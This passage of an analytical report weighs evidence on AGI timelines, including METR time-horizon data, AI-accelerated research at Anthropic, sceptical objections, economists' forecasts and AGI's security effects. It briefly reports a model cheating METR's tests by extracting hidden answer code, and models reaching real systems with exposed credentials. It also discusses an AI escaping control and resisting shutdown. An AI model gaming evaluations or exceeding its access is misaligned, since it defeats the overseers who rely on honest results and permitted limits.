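| Length of task at 80% success | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Date if doubling takes four months | Date if doubling takes seven months |
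|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |

If the November figure of a work week is a 50 percent horizon, and that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach a work-month at 50 percent success in about July 2027.

These calculations assume a constant doubling time, but the ten-year claim doesn't depend much on the exact doubling time. It would have to lengthen to almost fourteen months to push the projected date for reaching the work-year mark past the end of 2036.

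The sums also assume that a trend measured on short tasks continues on much longer ones. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. The November task set includes longer ones, but METR has to estimate how long some of them would take a person. The sums also assume that an agent that fails one time in five is good enough. That may be true when failure is obvious and the agent can easily try again, but not when a hidden mistake can bring down a power grid.

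Cheating also makes time-horizon estimates less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

The biggest assumption is that a month-long software task is like a month of somebody's job, which METR itself says is not the case. Its tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically. The people who set the times were also new to each task, so a "two-hour" task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project would often be faster.

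METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. These differences matter less if horizons grow exponentially in every field. If AI's horizon in some field is a thousand times shorter than in software, it is ten doublings behind, a lag of 40 months at the faster rate or 70 at the slower. AI would reach a horizon of one work-month in that field in August 2031 or July 2035, still within ten years. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though the data were often poorer. The argument fails for any kind of work in which AI isn't improving exponentially.

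### Mathematics and judgement

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are the clearest evidence that AI can do some intellectual work at the highest level. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and the community that maintains the checking software certified it the next day.

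These results show that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know. But proofs are unusual in that a machine can check whether they are right, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones. Developers have no such check for whether a merger was wise or a diplomat read a rival correctly, and the answer may take years to emerge. Alpöge also guided the approach and had a famous problem to aim at.

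A strong result in mathematics doesn't guarantee one in software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares models on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Results are worse on work without a clear answer. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that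 led Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

An AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't do an ordinary job at a research institute would not be AGI. It could still bring AGI closer if it were good enough at AI research, where much of the work is code and experiments that a machine can score.

### The feedback loop

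Better AI makes AI researchers more productive, and more productive researchers make better AI. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on two numbers. Suppose AI does all the research. Let *s* be the factor by which each doubling of AI ability speeds up research, and let *k* be how many times more research each doubling needs than the one before. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so *k* is greater than 1. Then

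time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × *k* / *s*.

If *s* is greater than *k*, each doubling takes less time than the last. With *s* = 2 and *k* = 1.5, if the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes nine and the third less than seven. If *s* stays at 2 but *k* is 3, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the work. More staff and computing power help in either case, but *s* stays low while people still do essential parts of the research or while experiments wait for scarce chips.

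It is much easier to see that AI is speeding up research than to tell whether *s* is greater than *k*. Until November 2026, outsiders had little good evidence even of the speed-up. METR had found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20 percent slower in early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a repeat of the study with newer tools probably understated their benefit, because many programmers refused to work without AI.

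Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that the new code was as good as the old and calculated that AI coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

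### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an investigation Anthropic let METR carry out inside the company, is the most direct evidence so far on the feedback loop. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff on the investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked to use the models nor were given the chance, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

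Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about the choice of method. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

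When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 would be too high an estimate of the speed-up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic may also have progressed slowly for a time before late 2025, which would make its later progress look faster.

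Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. A sceptic could have argued this from the public models alone.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this guess that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

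Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but a company would also give it if the missing material were merely embarrassing. METR could still disclose where the redactions mattered, and it kept control of its conclusions.

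*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. METR did use Anthropic's models for free. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the member's work.

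Anthropic's own estimates were not far from METR's. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

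The assessment doesn't show that AI can run the loop by itself. Anthropic's AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". The main estimate also comes from one company, and Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly.

### How far the speed-up could compound

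Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress is a bigger change than it sounds. She uses that doubling to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

AI progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Cotra estimates that they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain. Using the older growth rates for compute and algorithms, the figure would be a little over 3.

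Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' work and from compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays fixed, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and the human workforce isn't growing faster to make up for it. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising to hold progress at its new speed.

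Ten times the labour here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which a company can't achieve by hiring ten times as many people. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, an average of 12, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. In METR's 2025 study, programmers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

The answer is sensitive to the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. If labour has a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress takes only 2.7 times the labour. With a weight of 0.3, doubling the rate takes ten times the labour and tripling it takes 39 times.

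According to Cotra, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson that gives about the same result, provided that better software alone is enough to keep the loop accelerating. Both results therefore assume that *s* is greater than *k*. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some support for the assumption, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A year of faster progress can't confirm the assumption either, because AI could have given research a single large boost that fades as ideas get harder to find, and the first year would look much the same.

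Experiments are the most likely bottleneck, because researchers may wait weeks for the chips to test an idea that takes an afternoon to code. AI could ease this by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested that skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

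If that advantage held across a whole company, it would be like having 2.3 times as much compute for experiments. In Cotra's model this would make algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast, even with no further gain in labour.

However, there were only eight tasks, and in each one somebody had already decided what the research was for. METR's judgement test, which required models to design evaluations that researchers would find useful, was closer to deciding what is worth studying, and the models failed it completely. AI may therefore become very good at answering research questions while people still have to choose them. Progress could still stay well above its old rate, but relying on people to choose the questions would limit how much faster it could get.

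## Arguments that AGI is further off or will act slowly

People who reject the short-timeline argument usually think either that AI able to do most cognitive work is still decades away, or that it may come soon but will take decades to change offices, hospitals and armies. A state has more time for every measure if the first view is right, but more time for only some measures if only the second is right.

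### Power, chips, data and money

Negele and colleagues looked for bottlenecks that would make near-term AGI implausible and found none decisive, though their research stopped in November 2025. Electricity seemed the tightest limit. They cite an estimate that the world's AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts by 2027, slightly more than Poland's generating capacity. Power shortages had reportedly delayed several data centres due in 2025. Companies responded by running sites on mobile gas generators, converting old cryptocurrency mines and housing chips in large tents.

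Expansion also gets slower as data centres get bigger. A company going from 1,000 chips to 10,000 may only have to buy servers, but one going from 100,000 to a million may have to build power stations first, and its investors may want to see earlier projects pay off before they fund the next. Negele and colleagues therefore thought growth in compute might slow somewhat. They still expected very large increases by 2030, and cited experts who were confident a training run would reach 10²⁹ operations before then, about 1,000 times as many as the largest run at the time.

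Events in 2026 mostly count against an early stall. If outsiders are right that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ operations for Mythos Preview, the gap has shrunk from 1,000-fold to 100-fold. If growth continues at the recent rate of fourfold a year, a company would close it in the second half of 2029. AI companies' revenue was also growing faster in early 2026 than in 2025, which makes a sudden loss of funding less likely for now.

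A shortage of compute would delay AGI, but algorithms would keep improving. Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best system. If compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms make it 2.8 times as effective each year, reaching that level takes just under three years. If compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, it takes just under five. If AGI instead needs a millionfold increase, the same slowdown extends the wait from just under six years to almost ten. A shortage would therefore cause a longer delay if AGI were already further off. These estimates probably understate the delay, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

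By late 2024 developers were training on most of the good text on the internet, and some experts expected a shortage of new text to slow progress. Developers got around the shortage by relying more on reinforcement learning, but the resulting skills may not transfer to other tasks. Negele and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has learned to file American tax returns and struggles with European ones. If transfer is generally that poor, developers will have to build practice problems one occupation at a time, and AI that can do most jobs will arrive long after AI that excels at coding.

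### Whether language models lack something

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that larger language models will not lead to AGI. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed building AI around a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the results of the system's possible actions. He thinks language models lack a world model, lasting memory and the ability to plan.

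LeCun has also argued that a model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time will drift into error. If each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer off course, then

chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course = (1 − *e*)^*n*.

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 percent chance of containing no errors, and a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1 percent chance.

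The formula assumes that the model never notices or repairs a mistake. Current models often correct their mistakes, and Claude could not have helped to produce a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis if its errors had accumulated. But that proof was written in a language that lets a computer check every step. No comparable check exists for a long negotiation or a corporate reorganisation, so LeCun's worry could still be justified for such work.

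Other researchers have milder doubts. Negele and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, which argues that AGI may need several paradigm shifts. The report was written by experts nominated by 30 governments and several international bodies. One missing ability may be continual learning, which means continuing to learn from experience on the job. Without it, an AI would be of limited use, like a clever new employee who forgot each day's lessons overnight.

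The best reply is that developers can add what is missing to the models they already have. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a simulated world that an AI can move around in, and Nvidia's Cosmos helps developers build simulations for training robots. According to the newsletter Turing Post, Demis Hassabis spends more of his research time on world models than on anything else and calls them "critical components in getting to AGI". But these world models use Gemini, Google's main family of models, and he expects Gemini to be a key component of AGI too. If Hassabis is right, LeCun could be correct about what language models lack but wrong about how long adding it will take. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the matter, because a proof requires neither physical intuition nor a year's experience in a job.

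### Uneven ability

In 2025, AI models did some difficult tasks well but often failed at others that seem simpler, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier". Negele and colleagues report that Claude could sometimes do hours of work that would challenge a junior software engineer, but couldn't reliably run a small vending-machine business. Gemini 2.5 Pro excelled at difficult mathematics exams but failed in peculiar ways at selling T-shirts online. Other models struggled to notice a fourth stripe on an Adidas logo. AI tends to do well where clean data is plentiful, and badly where people rely on experience that nobody has written down.

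AI has progressed more slowly at physical work than at cognitive work, and impressive robot demonstrations often depend on a person operating the robot remotely. This lag affects the Metaculus forecast, whose definition of AGI requires robotics, but it doesn't delay AGI if the term means cognitive work.

The objection that AI can't handle long tasks has weakened most. Negele and colleagues extrapolated the trend as it stood in 2025 and calculated that AI would succeed at half of month-long software tasks by 2031. A similar extrapolation from METR's November 2026 figures gives mid-2027.

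Research without a clear path to the answer has been harder for AI. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* describes Aletheia, a mathematics agent that wrote a paper independently, disproved a decade-old conjecture and caught an error that cryptography experts had missed. When Google DeepMind tested it systematically on 700 open problems, it got most of them wrong. The test took place before the proofs of autumn 2026. A low success rate also matters less in mathematics than elsewhere, because mathematicians can check proofs and discard the bad ones.

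A test from October 2026 bears more directly on AI research automation. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published in a paper the models had never seen. In the human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best of them achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement.

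These results are early and cover only one invention, but they count against the expectation of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They are compatible with Claude Opus 5.5's strong results on TasteVal because TasteVal supplied the research questions, while Owen and Bye's agents had to come up with the new idea themselves.

### What benchmarks measure

A test has construct validity if it measures what its users think it measures. A law exam has some validity for people, because a graduate who passes can usually learn to interview a client. Passing is much weaker evidence of that ability in a model that has read thousands of past exams and never met a client. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that benchmarks track progress in AI methods but predict economic impact poorly.

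In February 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and other researchers proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability was lagging, according to a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026). An agent with an average score of 90 percent might always succeed at nine kinds of task and always fail at a tenth, or it might fail unpredictably one time in ten at every kind. A hospital could use the first agent by keeping it away from the tenth task, but somebody would have to check all of the second agent's work.

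Developers also tune their models to whichever benchmarks attract attention. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month, tests computer-generated at the moment of use, and question sets under strict access controls. They want organisations outside the leading laboratories to run these tests.

The main reply is that progress appears on several measures and has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that from April 2024 the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast as in the two years before. METR's time horizons began to grow about 40 percent faster in October 2024. The agreement between these measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend heavily on programming and other work that a computer can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way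 on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The finding of "almost twice as fast" also depends on how the index spaces its points, since a rise from 140 to 150 may not represent as much new ability as a rise from 150 to 160.

A benchmark score doesn't show when AI will be able to do a given job. But it is no longer plausible that the scores are mostly an illusion, because the Riemann hypothesis was not a test question with a leaked answer.

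### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Evidence from Google DeepMind supports both sides. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development, although AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, scored above that trend. Google attributed this to additional compute and organisational investment.

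Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that he did not claim the process runs on its own, and that he said humans would continue to oversee it.

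Both accounts could be true. AI can greatly speed up coding and debugging while the slowest step, perhaps waiting for experiments, still limits the overall pace. Kavukcuoglu also credited self-improvement with the faster launch schedule, under which Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But those models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the number of launches is a poor measure of how fast capability is growing.

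A company also has reason to understate acceleration in a safety report, where it counts as a risk, and to overstate it in a newspaper that investors read. The October report is better evidence because it rests on internal measurements, though it came out before three of the four models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from mid-November, also reports mixed results, with coding agents speeding up the company's research but performing unevenly.

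Google's finding makes it less likely that the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic is happening across the industry. This gives only limited support to later AGI timelines, because AGI would arrive as soon as one company built it.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The second objection is Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal" technology. This view doesn't depend on how soon a laboratory builds AGI. They count electricity and the internet, which transformed the world, as normal technologies too. They reject treating AI as "a separate species", a highly autonomous entity that may become superintelligent. They offer the phrase as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it, and a reader can accept the description but doubt the prediction.

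Their case depends on separating invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from the law-review site Jotwell, training a better language model is invention, using the model to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and widespread adoption of the tool by law firms is diffusion. On this account, most advances in generative AI so far have been inventions, with a little innovation. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, when people change what they do because the tool exists. In software, early adoption means individuals making simple apps with AI, and adaptation might mean software that is different for every user.

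The later stages depend on people and organisations, so faster invention doesn't necessarily speed them up. Adoption is slowest in safety-critical work, where *AI as Normal Technology* says it lags technical capability by decades. One of the essay's examples is a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often means the doctor already suspects an infection, so the tool looked better in development than it was in use. Mistakes like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to insist on trials with real patients. Those trials have to wait for patients to fall ill or recover, and a more capable model doesn't shorten that wait.

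A simple calculation shows why the speed of adoption matters so much. Suppose people must still do a share *h* of all work, AI does the rest instantly, and everyone moves to the work that remains. Then

largest possible gain in output per person = 1 / *h*.

If people are still needed for a fifth of the work, output can rise at most fivefold. The same technology could add very different amounts to annual growth, depending on how long that gain takes. A fivefold gain over 40 years adds about 4 percentage points a year, which would be remarkable but not unprecedented. If it took only ten years, it would add more than 17 points a year, which would be unlike anything in economic history.

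*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response from 2026, makes a weak criticism of the essay. It attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, which has no bearing on whether it is. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?* makes a better point by describing an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI in the not-too-distant future. AI capable of that would come close to meeting many definitions of AGI, so people who cite Narayanan as evidence that AGI is far away may be attributing to him a claim he doesn't make.

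Most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe come from existing organisations, but a new company that relies on AI from the start has no established practices to change. Competition from such companies could force existing ones to adopt AI faster. This is less likely in medicine or aviation, where newcomers face the same regulators as everyone else.

A more serious problem for the view that AI will be adopted slowly is that AI companies are among the quickest adopters. A laboratory needs no outside approval to use a new model in its own research, and its staff know how the model works. AI already writes most of the production code for Google's engineers. Slow adoption in hospitals would not slow the automation of AI research, so capability could advance quickly while the rest of the economy changed slowly.

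AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment. This fits slow diffusion, but most forecasters hadn't expected a large effect by now, so it is only weak evidence that diffusion will be slow. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are expanding their framework into a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027.

### What economists expect

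In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested how far economists share this view. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of invited experts completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the answers to correct for this.

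Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Research that now takes years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

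A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. The scenarios did not specify how widely people would use AI. Economists gave the slow scenario 38.6 percent on average, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters expected slower progress, giving the slow scenario 45 percent and the rapid one 12.6 percent.

Respondents then forecast the growth of the American economy, both overall and on the assumption that the rapid scenario came true. The median forecasts of annual growth were:

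| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The rapid scenario goes beyond AGI because it includes physical work. Even so, the median economist expected it to raise growth in the late 2040s by only one percentage point. Raising annual growth from 2.5 to 3.5 percent shortens the time an economy takes to double from 28 years to 20. Economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050 in this scenario, with about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, due to AI. They were far from certain, and their median range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1 to 7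 percent.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Better models may therefore not end the argument, since two economists could see AI reach the rapid scenario in 2029 and still disagree about growth in the 2040s.

The best reply to the economists is that the technologies in their historical comparisons always left people something essential to do. In the calculation above, the possible gain is fivefold if people must do a fifth of the work and a hundredfold if they must do one percent. If AI could do everything, including research, the supply of labour would no longer limit growth. Karger and colleagues cite theoretical models in which growth then keeps accelerating. They also cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 percent if AI can broadly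 replace human labour. By contrast, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add a total of only 1.1 to 1.6 percent to GDP over ten years, largely because he thinks AI can profitably take over few tasks in that time.

Progress since February 2026 has made the survey's odds on capability look too low. The software part of the moderate scenario requires AI to do almost all five-day freelance jobs by 2030. By November 2026, models could finish some week-long tasks, though not yet as reliably as the scenario requires. The growth forecasts for the rapid scenario have held up better, because they already assume very capable AI and nothing in 2026 has tested them.

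### What the objections do to the preparation window

If AGI is developed later than forecast, every deadline that depends on it also moves later. In the earlier example, a cyber-defence programme and a retraining system each have a lead time of seven years. Suppose AGI would arrive in five years if nothing slowed it down, but a power shortage delays it until year eight. The cyber-defence programme would then be ready one year early instead of two years late, and the retraining system would also gain three years.

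If AGI still arrives in five years but employers take another fifteen to adopt it widely, the state could wait thirteen years before starting the retraining system, while the cyber-defence programme would still be two years late. Sarma and colleagues likewise advise governments to base security measures on what AI can do and to adjust workforce policy as effects on the labour market appear.

| Objection | Window for security measures | Window for jobs and the economy |
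|---|---|---|
| Power, chips or money run short | Longer | Longer |
| Current designs lack something essential | Longer for threats that need the missing ability | Longer |
| Ability stays uneven | Unchanged for threats in fields where AI is already strong | Longer |
| Benchmarks overstate competence | Longer if the error extends to dangerous skills | Longer |
| Adoption is slow | Unchanged or shorter | Longer |

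AI's uneven abilities offer limited reassurance about security, because AI is strongest in code and mathematics, the skills that matter most for breaking into computer systems. A model that can't run a vending machine might still find a flaw in the software that controls a power grid. Some other threats depend less directly on AI's abilities, since a terrorist who wants to make a pathogen still needs a laboratory, and armed forces have to adopt AI before it can help them fight.

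Slow adoption can also shorten the window, because defenders have to adopt AI too. If hospitals and water companies take three years longer than expected to install AI that finds and repairs flaws in their systems, the lead time of the cyber-defence programme rises from seven years to ten. If AGI is five years away, the programme would then finish five years after AGI arrives instead of two. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions that run safety-critical services to adopt AI most slowly, and these are often the institutions that most need defending.

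## What AGI would change in military and civilian power

How much state readiness matters depends on how AGI would change states' power. The five problems Mitre described to the Senate differ enough that a government could reasonably worry about some and dismiss others.

### How each problem would arise

A wonder weapon would upset the balance of power before anyone could respond. Mitre's example is an AI that exploits flaws in an enemy's computer defences so well that its owner could attack first and leave the enemy unable to retaliate in cyberspace. The enemy would still have its missiles and aircraft, so the attack would be decisive only if it disabled those too.

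Broader shifts in military power would take longer and affect more of what armed forces do, including how they find each other while staying hidden, whether they choose a few precise weapons or many cheap ones, and how much they leave to commanders in the field. If AI made finding ships much easier than hiding them, a navy with a few large ships would become weaker relative to one with many small ones. Mitre thinks that adopting a new technology usually matters more in such shifts than inventing it first.

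Non-experts could use AGI as what Mitre calls a "malicious mentor" to explain each step in making a dangerous weapon. He accepts that knowing how to build a weapon isn't the same as building it, though AI agents might do some of the work. A small change in ability could still matter a great deal because the world's population is so large. Suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly pathogen if they could, which is about 800 people worldwide. If one in 10,000 of them has the skill, the expected number of capable attackers is 0.08. If AI raises that share to one in 100, the expected number is eight.

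The political scientist James Fearon considers this a bigger danger than wonder weapons. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he notes that making and delivering a biological weapon on a large scale is difficult and gives the authorities more chance to notice. A highly infectious pathogen would remove much of that protection, but experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective one. Fearon also expects AI to help small groups spread propaganda, which would reduce people's trust in each other and make it harder for governments to get anything done.

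An AI system would become an actor in its own right if it escaped its owners' control and pursued goals they had not intended. It might then resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve those goals while it was off. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. The companies' failure to contain them is some evidence that AI systems could escape control, but the models were working on tests that people had given them, which is far from resisting shutdown.

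Instability could arise before AGI exists, and even if it never does, because states act on what they think their rivals are about to have. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that if AI improves gradually, a state that is behind loses more by attacking its rival's AI programme than by waiting. If the state expects a sudden jump that would leave it defenceless, attacking may seem less bad than waiting. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close it really is. A false rumour of a breakthrough could therefore be as dangerous as an actual breakthrough.

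### A million programmers

Mitre's thought experiment, in which a company can suddenly supply the equivalent of a million top programmers, is mainly about computer security. He said this could significantly disrupt the balance between attack and defence, but did not say which side would gain.

An intelligence agency with a limited number of skilled hackers has to choose its targets. With a million, it could put 1,000 on each of the 1,000 most widely used programs and search them all at once. Defenders could do the same, but an attacker may need only one way in. If a system has *n* exploitable flaws and its defenders have an independent chance *q* of fixing each one, then

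chance that at least one flaw remains = 1 − *q*^*n*.

If a program has 100 flaws and defenders have a 99 percent chance of fixing each, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one remains. At 99.9 percent this falls to about 10 percent, and at 99.99 percent to 1 percent. Human teams can rarely be that thorough, but a million programmers might be, so defenders could gain more in the long run, especially if they check new software before releasing it.

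Customers remain vulnerable to a software flaw until they install the repair. Suppose a company finds a flaw and writes a repair immediately, but its customers take 30 days to install it. If attackers need 200 days to find the same flaw, the customers are safe. If a million programmers help the attackers find it in two days, the customers are exposed for 28 days, even though the company found it first.

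Customers can't simply hand the installation to AI. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that attacks suit automation because it is easy to tell whether a malicious program has run. Defenders often can't tell whether an action has worked, and they are changing systems that people are using. A bad repair can shut down a company's network just as an attack would. Martin reports that Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon does recommend starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence.

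It would also matter who got the programmers first. If the company let software makers use them several months before anyone else, they could repair many flaws in advance. If a hostile state stole the model, it would have the head start instead. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that once both sides have similar tools, the advantage would move to areas where people can still add something, such as recruiting an insider or attacking physical equipment through its computers.

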